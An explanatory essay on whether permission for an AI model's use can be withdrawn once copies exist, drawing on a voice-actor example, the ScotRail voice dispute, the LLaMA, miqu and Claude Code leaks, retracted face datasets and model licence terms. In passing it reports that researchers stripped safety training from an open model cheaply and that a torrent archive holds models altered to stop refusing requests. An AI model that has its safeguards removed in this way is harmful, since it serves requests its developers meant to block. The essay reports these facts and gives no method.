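# Can consent to an AI deployment be withdrawn once copies exist?

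## What is permitted, who permits it and what withdrawal demands

An AI model usually depends on several permissions. Its developer licenses it to others, people agree that it may learn from their writing, photographs or voices, and businesses pay for versions adapted to their own work. In principle, many of these permissions can be withdrawn. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. But a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files can copy, alter and run them without further help from its makers. By the time someone withdraws permission, copies may therefore be on machines that they don't control and may not know about. The effect of withdrawing then depends on what the person demands and from whom.

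### A voice actor and a speech model

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who makes recordings for a text-to-speech system, a program that reads text aloud, and permits their use only for narrating audiobooks. Suppose, to add some detail, that an audiobook publisher orders the voice and a speech company builds it. The company takes a general speech model from another firm, the developer, and trains it further on the actor's recordings. The result is called a fine-tune. Like every trained model, it consists of weights, often billions of numbers stored in files, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. It matters to the actor whether the extra training changes the original weights or leaves them alone and puts all the changes into a small separate file, called an adapter or LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation).

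For two years the company keeps the files on its own servers, and the publisher sends text over the internet and gets audio back. The voice is therefore a hosted model, one that runs only on machines its provider controls. The publisher also builds a talking guide to its catalogue, in which a language model writes replies that are spoken in the actor's voice. The language model works from a system prompt, the standing text instructions it receives before a user's message. The publisher's prompt gives it a name and a chatty, slightly old-fashioned manner. The name, manner and voice make up a persona, a recognisable character that a model presents. Some of that persona comes from training, and some comes from the prompt, a paragraph of text that anyone could retype.

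Then the company publishes the weights. The voice is now an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, whatever the licence, and strangers begin to make derived versions. One quantises it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at its original 16 bits per weight and 405 at 8 bits. A speech model is far smaller to begin with, and the quantised voice runs on a laptop. Another stranger merges the voice with a second speech model, in the simplest method by averaging the two sets of weights number by number, and gets a speaker with something of both. A third never downloads the weights, but uses distillation, training a small model of his own on hours of audio he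 had already collected from the hosted version.

All of them upload their results under new names. All of this is common. Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that public repositories hold millions of models, and that a substantial share of these are fine-tunes, merges and quantisations of comparatively few originals.

At this point the actor changes her mind.

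### Who gave permission for what

She is one of several parties who gave permission. The developer licensed its speech model to the company for adaptation. The publisher ordered the fine-tune, and may have supplied training scripts or lent its brand to the guide. Each party could want to withdraw for unrelated reasons, and each has different means of withdrawing still available.

The developer controls its own servers and future releases. If the company used the speech model only through those servers, the developer could cut off access at any time. But the company has the weights, so the developer has only the licence to rely on, and whether it may revoke that depends on contract and copyright law. The publisher can switch off its talking guide and delete the system prompt. Its control over the voice itself depends on its contract with the company and on whether it ever received a copy of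 the files.

The actor can refuse to make new recordings, but she does not hold the model's weights or run the server, and she may have a contract only with the company. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consent can give access to something otherwise protected and can also create obligations on both sides. An actor who took a fee for a fixed term has done both, and her obligations may hinder her when she wants to withdraw access.

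A dispute in Scotland shows how a demand for withdrawal can be passed from one party to another. In 2021 the voiceover artist Gayanne Potter made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech technology firm. According to the BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*, published in May 2025, she understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years after the recordings, she recognised a synthetic voice called Iona as her own. In 2025 the train operator ScotRail began using Iona for announcements, and Potter asked for it to be removed from the trains. ScotRail replied that the dispute was between her and ReadSpeaker. ReadSpeaker said it had already addressed her concerns several times. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data.

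What Potter had permitted is in dispute. Brady reported for the broadcaster LBC that Potter had signed "standard terms" giving ReadSpeaker the rights to the recordings, and that Potter argues she could not have consented in 2021 to a technology that did not then exist in its current form. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, says that Potter's contract allowed the sale of her voice for AI purposes and that she was unaware of this. If that is right, she was trying to withdraw a permission she had not known she was giving.

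### Stop, delete, undo

The actor in the invented case could be demanding that the company *stop* future use of her voice, *delete* copies, or *undo* the influence of her recordings on models that have already learned from them. If she wants copies deleted, she has to specify which ones: the recordings, the weights, or the audio that people have already made. Angry letters tend to combine all three demands as "take my voice out", and the company can often meet one but not another.

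As long as the company alone holds the weights, it can easily stop the deployment by turning the service off. How soon it does so may depend on what the actor agreed to. ElevenLabs, a speech company, runs a library in which people offer clones of their own voices to other customers for pay. Under its *Voice Library Addendum* (March 2026 version), an owner may remove her voice at any time, but customers who have already added it can use it until a notice period ends, and they keep access to the audio they generate before then. The company's help page, *What is a notice period?*, gives a range of three months to two years, with better pay for longer periods. If an owner has set no period, all customers lose the voice at once. She can lengthen the period later but never shorten it. Because customers can use the voice only through the company's service, removal does stop them from generating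 new audio, though it can take up to two years to do so if she accepted a longer notice period for better pay.

Operators routinely delete training data without undoing its influence on the model. *Alania-2* is a Turkish speech system that clones customers' voices, and its developers keep the weights private. Under the policy set out in *Alania-2* (2026), the operator deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. The deletion does not change the cloned voice that the service sells, because the trained model no longer needs the recordings.

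Removing what a model learned from the actor can be simple or nearly hopeless, depending on how the company built her voice. If everything the model learned from her is in an adapter, the company can delete that one file and leave the developer's original weights unchanged. But the company may since have added her recordings, or audio generated by the fine-tune, to the training data for its next general model, in which case there is no single file to delete. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that once a model has learned the patterns in a body of work, later models can train on synthetic data from the first one, which makes the original work irrelevant to them. The company could stop selling the actor's voice and delete both the recordings and the fine-tune, and still be selling a model that had learned from her.

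Once the weights are published, the company can meet every demand on its own systems, but a quantised copy on a stranger's laptop will still read aloud. Some consent forms include a similar limit. *HABIT* is a video dataset of people handling objects, for training robots, and its participants may ask to withdraw at any time. According to *HABIT* (2026), if a participant asks before public release, the researchers delete all video and derived data containing that person, including backups. After release, they remove the person's recordings from the mirrors they control within fourteen business days, leave them out of future versions and stop using them in their own training. The form includes a warning that copies already downloaded by third parties "cannot be recalled". It is candid about what withdrawal achieves before and after release, but it deals with data, and a model that someone had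 trained on the videos before the withdrawal would keep what it had learned.

The company can also undo the training without stopping the old model's use. If it trains a replacement without the actor's recordings, nothing in the new model derives from them, but the old model stays in circulation.

Potter got some of what she asked for. ScotRail had said that passengers would get used to Iona. By August 2025, after people had raised the matter with ministers and in the Scottish parliament, it was working on a replacement, as the BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* reported. In December it introduced a new synthetic voice on one class of train, with others to follow in 2026. Claridge traces the new voice to eighteen studio sessions with a ScotRail employee. ScotRail's change shows that a customer was ceasing to use Iona, but not whether ReadSpeaker had deleted anything.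 By November 2026 ReadSpeaker's catalogue page, *Scottish English text to speech voices*, listed only a male voice called Aidan, so the firm no longer offered Iona there. But ReadSpeaker could remove a voice from its catalogue and still keep the model, and it also licenses voices that run on customers' own infrastructure, which a catalogue change would not affect.

### Losing the right and losing the means

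If the actor's withdrawal is legally valid against everyone, the stranger with the quantised copy loses the right to use her voice, but the model on his laptop runs as well as before. If he keeps using her voice, he is acting wrongfully, and she may have a claim against him if she can find him.

Customers can also lose access to a model while their rights under the contract continue. If a provider shuts down a hosted model in June, for example, customers who paid until December can no longer use it, though they may have a claim to a refund.

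A developer that hosts a model has both kinds of power over it, and publishing the model leaves the developer with at most the legal kind. Toh and Jain write that a developer can monitor and rate-limit the use of a model it hosts, detect and investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model, but can do none of this for a downloaded copy. This supports their argument for keeping the most capable models off public repositories, but people with a stake in open models accept it too. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of models, and writes with colleagues that a provider can block users of a hosted model at any time, while models on local machines are harder or impossible to monitor. They also count it as a benefit that local users can keep the same version whatever the developer decides.

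The repository that distributes the files sits between the company and the laptop, and it can take a model down. The platforms Fish Audio and VoiceDub did this with 47 clones of French actors' voices, according to the OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026), although those actors had never given permission in the first place. A takedown deprives new users of a convenient source, though how many casual users this deters is an empirical question. It does not affect the copies that people already have.

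### Pistilli and Trevelin on consent

Pistilli and Trevelin, who also work at Hugging Face, argue that nobody can meaningfully withdraw consent to AI training. They contrast training with settings where consent works, such as medicine. A patient agrees to a particular procedure with known risks, carried out by identifiable people within a definite time, and she can back out. They argue that consent to training has none of these limits and fails because of problems of scope and time. They also describe a third problem, less directly related to withdrawal, which they call an "autonomy trap": people consent to systems that later narrow their own choices.

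The scope problem is that the actor agreed with audiobooks in mind, but the same model can deliver hate speech in her voice, endorse a politician or give financial advice. Nobody could have listed for her in advance everything it might say. As developers train the model further, the link between her agreement and its output weakens, which Pistilli and Trevelin call "representational drift". Actors may not even know the terms they agree to. In *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025), a study of the risks voice actors face from AI, one participant discovered only after signing an audiobook contract that it allowed replication of the voice.

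Part of this argument seems to prove too much. People often consent to a kind of thing without foreseeing every instance, and an actor can rule out political advertising without reading every advertisement. If someone uses her voice in one anyway, she can complain that they broke the agreement, but she has no consent to withdraw because she never permitted that use. The stronger point is that the limit exists only in the contract. Nothing in the weights enforces it, so a stranger who downloads them can make the voice read anything.

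The temporality problem is the one that directly concerns withdrawal, and it has three parts. The first is persistence. The recordings leave a trace in the weights, and Pistilli and Trevelin say that no one can remove it cleanly without completely retraining the model, which is slow and expensive and may still leave residual effects. The second is evolution. Developers keep training and modifying the model, and firms that build on it often lack the original dataset and cannot tell whose consent they would need to seek again. The third is multiplication. Generated speech spreads across the internet, future models learn from it, and the connection between the original permission and the latest use weakens each time. They call this "consent decay". They conclude that the GDPR's rights to withdraw consent and to have data erased are very likely not respected over the life of an AI model.

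How much of this applies to the actor depends on facts that the general argument leaves out. Persistence is a serious obstacle for a model trained on an enormous mixed collection, but a much smaller one for a fine-tune in an adapter. The remark about residual effects also needs qualifying, because a model trained from scratch on data without her recordings inherits nothing from the old weights. Her influence can return only if the new data include speech that the old model generated, or if the developer starts from the old weights after all. So with full retraining, persistence is no longer an obstacle to withdrawal, but multiplication still is.

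Persistence is also a separate obstacle from copying. It would be a problem even if the model existed only once, on a locked server. Machine unlearning is a family of methods that try to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Even if somebody perfected it, copying would still defeat the actor, because the stranger would keep the old file after the company cleaned its own.

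### The impossibility argument

The trouble with copies has an argument of its own, which is short enough to set out in premises:

1. A withdrawal of permission succeeds only if everyone stops using every copy of the model and every version derived from it.
2. Nobody can ensure this for copies outside their control.
3. So once such copies exist, a withdrawal fails.

The premises deal only with use. Someone who wanted deletion or undoing as well would set the bar in the first premise higher still.

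The conclusion goes a little further than the premises. If nobody can ensure that all use ends, then nobody can guarantee that a withdrawal will succeed, but it might still succeed because the people with copies comply or lose interest. To conclude that withdrawal fails, the argument also needs the premise that somebody does continue to use a copy. That is a safe assumption for a famous language model, but it could be false for a model fine-tuned on one audiobook narrator's voice and downloaded a few dozen times.

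Rejecting the first premise requires showing that a withdrawal can do its job while some use continues. One way might be to define success by what the person wanted. Potter wanted her voice off the trains, and a train operator can grant that regardless of what remains on a server in Sweden. This view needs a standard for how much use must stop, and the standard cannot simply be however much turned out to be feasible. It would probably have to vary with the harm, since a single remaining copy of a narrator's voice may do her little damage, or a great deal if somebody uses it to defraud her relatives.

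Another way to reject the premise is to deny that successful withdrawal depends on other people's conduct. Pistilli and Trevelin mention with some sympathy a proposal by Catherine Flick, who builds on the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, to treat informed consent as a waiver of normative expectations. The actor is normally entitled to expect that nobody will synthesise her voice, and by consenting she waives that expectation. On this view she would withdraw consent by restoring the expectation, much as a host who tells a guest to leave has ended the invitation even if the guest stays. A defender of the premise will answer that the guest is still there. So the critic would also have to show that restoring the expectation does something for the actor, for instance that it helps her win damages or gets repositories and businesses to act when they otherwise wouldn't.

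The second premise is a claim about power, and a counterexample would defeat it. A technical counterexample would be weights that stop working unless the issuer keeps renewing a permission, even on machines the issuer does not own. The lock would have to survive what strangers did to the actor's voice, since anyone who can quantise and merge a file can also try to remove the lock from it. Experience with other safeguards inside weights is not encouraging. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The counterexample could also be legal or commercial, because someone can control a model's use without owning the machines it runs on. If nearly all use passes through a handful of repositories, cloud providers and businesses that obey court orders, someone who can get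 those few to act may come close to ending it.

What counts as close enough depends on what "ensure" means. If it means making certain, the second premise is very hard to deny, but nobody can ensure that people obey any other prohibition either. If it means making highly probable, the premise is an empirical claim, and testing it requires finding out who kept using released models after someone tried to withdraw them.

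## What happened when released or leaked models were withdrawn

The evidence comes from a few well-reported cases and one careful study of withdrawn datasets. Some cases are leaks, in which the owner never gave the public permission. In others, the owner released a model and later withdrew it. The law treats these very differently, but the practical problem is the same, which is that strangers have files the owner doesn't want them to have.

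### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files, and Meta approved applications case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the model was soon available through a variety of torrents, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Torrent users download pieces of files from each other rather than from a central server, so Meta could not stop the distribution by having a single machine switched off.

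Meta publicly defended its release strategy and tried to have some of the copies removed. On 20 March, seventeen days after the link appeared, a contractor sent a copyright complaint on its behalf to GitHub, a site where programmers publish code in project folders called repositories. In the complaint, Meta (2023) named one repository, llama-dl, which offered a script for downloading the weights. The contractor added that, based on a representative number of forks (users' own copies of the repository), all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent. Because of that statement, and because the network had more than a hundred repositories, GitHub applied the complaint to all 403 of them. Hugging Face also removed some uploads of the weights.

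Neither step affected the torrents. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to ask what it had done to track the model's distribution and whether it had sent takedown notices (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*). They wrote that open models, once released, will always be available to bad actors. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and taken down shortly after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Stanford could end the public demonstration because it ran on the university's own servers, but Meta had no such control over the leaked copies of LLaMA.

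Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak was the worst of both worlds, since the model was still relatively closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. The same worry applies to takedowns, because removing the easily found copies mainly inconveniences people who would have obeyed the rules or who lack the patience to look further.

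The second leak went differently because the owner hardly objected. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried it noticed that it scored very well and used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said a few days later that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise its own copy.

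Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask for the files to be taken down. The page was still up when VentureBeat published its article. By then somebody had converted the model back to a higher-precision format. This can't restore the detail lost in quantisation, but it makes a model easier to train further, and fine-tuned versions followed.

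Mistral never tried to withdraw miqu, so the case should not count as a failed withdrawal. Mensch described the model as old and said that the company had made good progress since, so he may have thought that fighting the leak would do more harm than the leak itself. The case is better evidence about timing, because derived versions appeared within days, before Mistral had confirmed that the model was its own. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak (Mensch did not say), but it did not prevent anyone from running the file.

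### Two releases that their owners took back

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM 2, which they described as one of the most powerful language models with open weights. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later because the team had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that the company requires before a release, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. They could argue that they were entitled to do so because Microsoft had published it under the permissive Apache licence.

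404 Media concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet, but its article shows only that copies were easy to find about a week later. Still, it is hard to see how Microsoft could have acted faster. It controlled the original page and acted on the day of release, but was too late because many enthusiasts were watching for this kind of release. The deletion may even have helped the copies spread by giving people who would otherwise have ignored the model a reason to save it.

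Microsoft withdrew the model because it had skipped a test, not because it had found the model dangerous. If the model had later passed the test, the surviving copies would have been harmless by Microsoft's own standard. If it had failed, the deletion would have left people who already had copies with an unsafe model and no corrected version.

In 2024 Runway, a company that makes tools for generating images and video, removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, nearly two years after publishing it there. People had already built many fine-tunes and adapters on the model, and other users soon provided mirrors of the original. Programs that fetched the weights from Runway's address stopped working until someone pointed them to a mirror, while programs with a local copy kept working. Even a removal this late can disrupt businesses that never kept their own copy,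 at least briefly.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Claude models on servers that Anthropic controls. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a new version that mistakenly included a 59.8-megabyte file from which anyone could reconstruct the original source code, about 512,000 lines. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, was among the first to notice, and people soon copied the code to GitHub.

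Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, explains that the leak exposed the software that works with the model's system prompts. It revealed how Claude Code assembles the context for a request and turns the request into a series of actions. The leak contained no weights, so Anthropic could still cut off anyone's access to Claude itself, but it could not undo what competitors had learned about how the product around it worked.

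Anthropic deleted the faulty Claude Code release the same day. Late that evening, GitHub received Anthropic's copyright complaint about the user nirholas's repository and nearly a hundred of its forks. The complaint again stated that all or most forks infringed to the same extent as the original, and GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories, Ars Technica reported. Many were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. The developer Theo lost a fork that contained no leaked code, only an edit he had proposed to another part of the project (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic told TechCrunch that the scale of the removal was an accident (*Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos*, 2026). Within hours, it had reduced the complaint to one repository and 96 forks, a figure that PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* also gives.

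Several accounts, including Jenkins and Heise's *Claude Code Leak*, describe this as 8,100 takedown notices or requests. GitHub's note, as quoted by Ars Technica, describes one complaint that GitHub applied to a whole network of forks. A year earlier, GitHub had applied a complaint from Anthropic (2025) to 438 repositories for the same reason that it had applied Meta's to 403. Each of these numbers is the size of a network, and nobody had checked every repository in it for infringing material. According to figures that Jenkins takes from GitHub's transparency report, GitHub received only 2,661 copyright notices in 2025, but they affected 47,288 repositories, or nearly 18 per notice.

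After the correction, the complaint covered 97 repositories, around one in 84 of those that GitHub had disabled, so the number of disabled repositories is a poor measure of how many copies of a leak existed. An owner who demands quick, broad removal will probably also affect bystanders, who then complain. Gergely Orosz, a newsletter writer quoted by PiunikaWeb, called the episode an abuse of copyright notices.

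By then a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight. The result, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, with about 100,000 bookmarks. According to Slashdot, Jin said the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code may still count as a derivative work of the original, but stresses that no court has tested the question. Claw-Code was still online when she wrote on 30 April.

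The rewrite matters because a complaint about copies depends on finding copies. An AI system that can rewrite a large program overnight makes it easy to turn an infringing copy into something that shares little or no text with the original. The same is true of a system prompt, such as the one behind the voice actor's talking guide. Weights are harder to replace this way, because distillation takes computing power and many outputs, and the imitation is usually worse. The Claude Code case is therefore better evidence of what happens when somebody withdraws prompts and software than when somebody withdraws weights.

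In early November 2026, an anonymous account uploaded files to Hugging Face and described them as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model. The claim is unconfirmed. The *numbat* page by burner22 gives the full size as about 7.72 terabytes in 772 parts, but lists only the first part. Nobody could run the model from that part alone, so even if the claim is true, this was at most a leak of the design and a sample of the weights.

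### Retracted face datasets

None of these cases shows how many people kept using the files, because running a model on a laptop leaves no public trace. But researchers who use a dataset usually name it in their papers, so those users can be counted.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined two datasets that their creators had retracted. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's set of photographs of well-known people. DukeMTMC was surveillance video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, and the people in it had not consented, according to the survey *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020). Both datasets disappeared from their official sites in 2019 after an investigation by Harvey and LaPlace and press reports. Peng and colleagues date both retractions to April, but *Data and its (dis)contents* dates the removal of DukeMTMC to 2 June.

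The researchers listed the derivatives of each dataset, meaning cropped, cleaned or relabelled versions and models trained on it. They then collected the papers that cited the original or a derivative, about 1,400 for each dataset, and one of them read a sample of roughly 20% to see which papers had used the data. Counting derivatives, the sample contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers from 2020, the year after the retraction. If the sample is representative, the totals for that year were about 270 and 365. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives missing from their list.

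The availability of the files makes the comparison more interesting:

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with original images | Five still available | Two still available |
| Models trained on it | In 20 GitHub repositories | None found |
| Uses in 2020, in the 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

DukeMTMC was the more thoroughly deleted of the two datasets, but the sample still contains more uses of it. Most researchers no longer needed the original because they worked with derivatives such as DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped subset for testing whether a program can recognise the same person on different cameras. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, anyone with the original could make this subset automatically. People who want data deleted may find a list of its derivatives more useful than another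 search for the original.

With MS-Celeb-1M, the trained models are the larger problem, since deleting every photograph would not have changed them. Microsoft had allowed the data to be used only for non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 repositories that the study originally found with such models repeated that restriction. Peng and colleagues also quote an online comment that more or less everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". They call their evidence on commercial use tentative and anecdotal, and a few forum posts can't show what companies do. But the posts make it easy to believe that people lose track of a restriction, or choose to ignore it, once the data have been used to train a model.

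The retractions may still have had some effect. Nobody knows how many papers would have used the data without them, and authors who published in 2020 may have run their experiments before the retraction. The creators also gave other researchers little reason to stop. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but the explanation never appeared in official channels. Someone who found a copy in 2020 could reasonably have thought the project's website had merely gone offline.

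A clear instruction from a body with some power can do more. In 2020 the reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted a paper on condition that its authors remove all results on DukeMTMC, reproduce the work on other datasets and say that nobody should use DukeMTMC any longer. This deleted no copies, but it made using them less attractive, since academics want their papers accepted. Peng and colleagues compare the continued use of withdrawn datasets to the continued citing of retracted articles, and argue that publication venues should check for both.

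Use may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 21 GitHub projects still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and reports only four in December 2022. The fall may be real, but the later count came from a Google search for the dataset's name together with the word "GitHub", which could easily miss a project that mentions the data only in its code. The paper also describes the withdrawn datasets as no longer publicly available, although Peng and colleagues had found MS-Celeb-1M in two public archives the year before.

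### The chance that every copy disappears

If a withdrawal succeeds only when no copy remains, success becomes much less likely as the number of holders grows. Suppose each holder independently deletes with probability 0.99. The chance that all *n* holders delete is then 0.99^*n*. This is about 38% for 97 holders, the number of repositories in Anthropic's corrected complaint, and about 2% for 403, the number in Meta's case. On average, roughly four of the 403 would keep their copies. For a 95% chance that all 403 delete, each would have to delete with a probability of about 0.99987, or roughly one refusal in 7,900.

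This only illustrates how fast near-universal compliance stops being enough, because the 0.99 is an invented figure. The repository counts are real, but they leave out everyone who downloaded the files and never put them on GitHub.

The assumption that holders decide independently is also doubtful, and it can be wrong in either direction. Copies on GitHub share a host. If there is a 99% chance that the host acts on a complaint and removes every copy at once, the chance that they all disappear is 99%, whether there are 97 or 403. Other shared causes work more slowly, such as people deleting an old model to free up space when a better one comes out.

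In the opposite case, people keep a copy because others are deleting theirs. At the extreme, someone nearly always keeps a copy, but no two holders ever do so at the same time. The chance that all 97 holders delete is then 1 − 97 × 0.01, or 3%. For 403 holders it can be zero, even though each still deletes with probability 0.99. A 0.99 chance that each holder deletes is therefore consistent with almost any probability that they all do.

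Some people now save copies of open models before anyone withdraws them. *LibreAGI* (2026), an article on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only site that preserves these models by torrent. Members earn credit for seeding, which means keeping files available for others to download, at four times the usual rate when theirs is the only copy. At the end of November 2026, the site's public catalogue held 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. In 23 of them, somebody had altered the model so that it no longer refuses requests. All the original repositories were still on Hugging Face.

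Pirate Face, a similar service, advertises that its links to open models "can never be taken down", but even a permanent torrent link works only while somebody is seeding the model. llama.garden, another index of model torrents, has a button for reporting that a model has no seeders left. Copies do disappear through neglect, but the owner can't control when this happens and has no good way to confirm that the last copy is gone.

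### How the cases compare

| Case | How the files got out | What the owner did | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Leak from a restricted release | GitHub complaint after 17 days | Torrents |
| miqu, 2024 | Leak by a customer's employee | Asked for attribution | The upload and derived versions |
| WizardLM 2, 2024 | Official release | Deleted it within hours | Re-uploads |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Official release | Removed its page after nearly two years | Mirrors and derived versions |
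| Claude Code, 2026 | File included by mistake | GitHub complaint the same day | An AI-assisted rewrite |
| MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, 2019 | Official releases | Took down the official sites | Derived datasets and, for MS-Celeb-1M, the original and trained models |

Reacting quickly helped less than one might expect. Microsoft and Anthropic reacted within a day and Meta took more than two weeks, yet something usable survived in all three cases. In each case, people wanted the files and knew how to copy them. The owners could remove files from their own pages, and could sometimes get them removed from GitHub or Hugging Face by asking those companies. What survived was either on machines where there was no such company to ask, or in a form that the original complaint did not cover.

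The cases differ in how much the surviving copies harmed the people affected. Mistral already had better models. Anthropic kept control of its weights, which competitors could not reconstruct from the leaked code. The people filmed at Duke were worse off, because researchers' continued use of the footage harmed them and they could not change the faces it showed.

These cases are strong evidence against any promise to retrieve every copy of a famous model. They are much weaker evidence about models in general, because successful withdrawals are less likely to be reported. WizardLM 2 made the news because people had saved it. A company that sends weights to the wrong customer and persuades the customer to delete them that afternoon has no reason to tell a journalist. An obscure fine-tune also gets little attention if its maker deletes the only upload before anyone downloads it, although *LibreAGI*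 does point out that the files disappear in such a case. The voice actor's model may be closer to that case than to LLaMA. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a thief who steals weights and uses them quietly doesn't make the news either.

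## Whether a developer can revoke a model licence

Microsoft could delete its page for WizardLM 2, but the Apache licence gave it no way to revoke permission from people who had already downloaded the model. Some other developers reserve a right to end their licences. The effect of that right depends on the licence's wording, whether anyone can own a model's weights, and who holds the copy.

### What four licences allow

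The permissive licences, which come from ordinary software, are the hardest to revoke. Under the *Apache License 2.0*, each contributor gives users a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". A separate patent licence ends if the user brings a patent suit over the work, but the copyright licence continues. The much shorter MIT licence doesn't mention revocation. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that more than half used one of these two licences, with 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.

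The early versions of Stable Diffusion came with *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a responsible AI licence (RAIL) from CompVis, the academic group that helped to develop the model. The copyright grant is again "irrevocable", but users must avoid a list of harmful uses and impose the same restrictions on anyone who gets the model from them. Unusually, clause 7 also lets the licensor "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that violates the licence, update the model electronically and modify its output, and it requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version".

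CompVis has no connection to the weights on a stranger's laptop, so it cannot switch them off remotely, even though this looks on paper like a power to do so. The legal power covers only use that breaks the licence, so someone who keeps to the list can go on using the model indefinitely. The duty to use the latest version comes closer to a forced update, but CompVis attached no penalty to ignoring it. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, Responsible AI Licenses, the group behind this family of licences, says the licensor may use the same power in a sister licence at its discretion. It also warns that licence restrictions may not be enough to prevent misuse of openly released models.

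Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) does not use the word "irrevocable" in its grant. Meta may terminate the agreement if a user breaches any term, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". A company could commit a breach simply by distributing a product containing Llama without prominently displaying the words "Built with Llama". The licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone on the ground that Llama infringes the user's own intellectual property, so a novelist who runs Llama 4 would lose her licence if she sued Meta on the ground that the model infringed the copyright in her books.

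The Community License of Stability AI (2024), the company behind the later versions of Stable Diffusion, goes further. It grants a "revocable" permission, which ends automatically if the user's annual revenue passes $1 million, even if none of that revenue comes from the model. On termination the user must delete the model and all "Derivative Works", which Stability defines to include fine-tunes, adapters and models derived from the original model's output. Meta's deletion clause covers only the Llama materials, including any portion of them. Meta could argue that a fine-tune still contains a portion of Llama, but this would be harder to argue for a distilled model, which contains none of the original weights.

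| Licence | Copyright grant | What ends it | What the user must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | "Irrevocable" | Nothing; a patent suit ends only the patent licence | – |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | "Irrevocable" | Nothing; a patent suit ends only the patent licence | – |
| Llama 4 | Neither "revocable" nor "irrevocable" | Termination by Meta for breach, or an intellectual property suit over Llama | Delete Llama 4 and stop using it |
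| Stability AI Community License | "Revocable" | Termination by Stability for breach, an intellectual property suit, or revenue above $1 million | Delete the model and everything derived from it |

Even a licence described as "revocable" may not let the developer end it at will. Stability's agreement lasts until someone terminates it under its terms, and the termination clause lets the company do that only when the user is in breach. Stability could argue that the word "revocable" lets it end the licence for any reason. A user could answer that the detailed clause sets out when the company may end it, and that one adjective elsewhere can't override that. The agreement doesn't settle which reading is correct.

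### What a revocation needs

Suppose a developer has published a model's weights and now wants everyone to stop using them. To do this through its licence, it needs:

1. a right over the weights, so that other people need its permission to use them;
2. a term that lets it end the permission;
3. a way of telling the people who have copies;
4. a holder it can find and sue.

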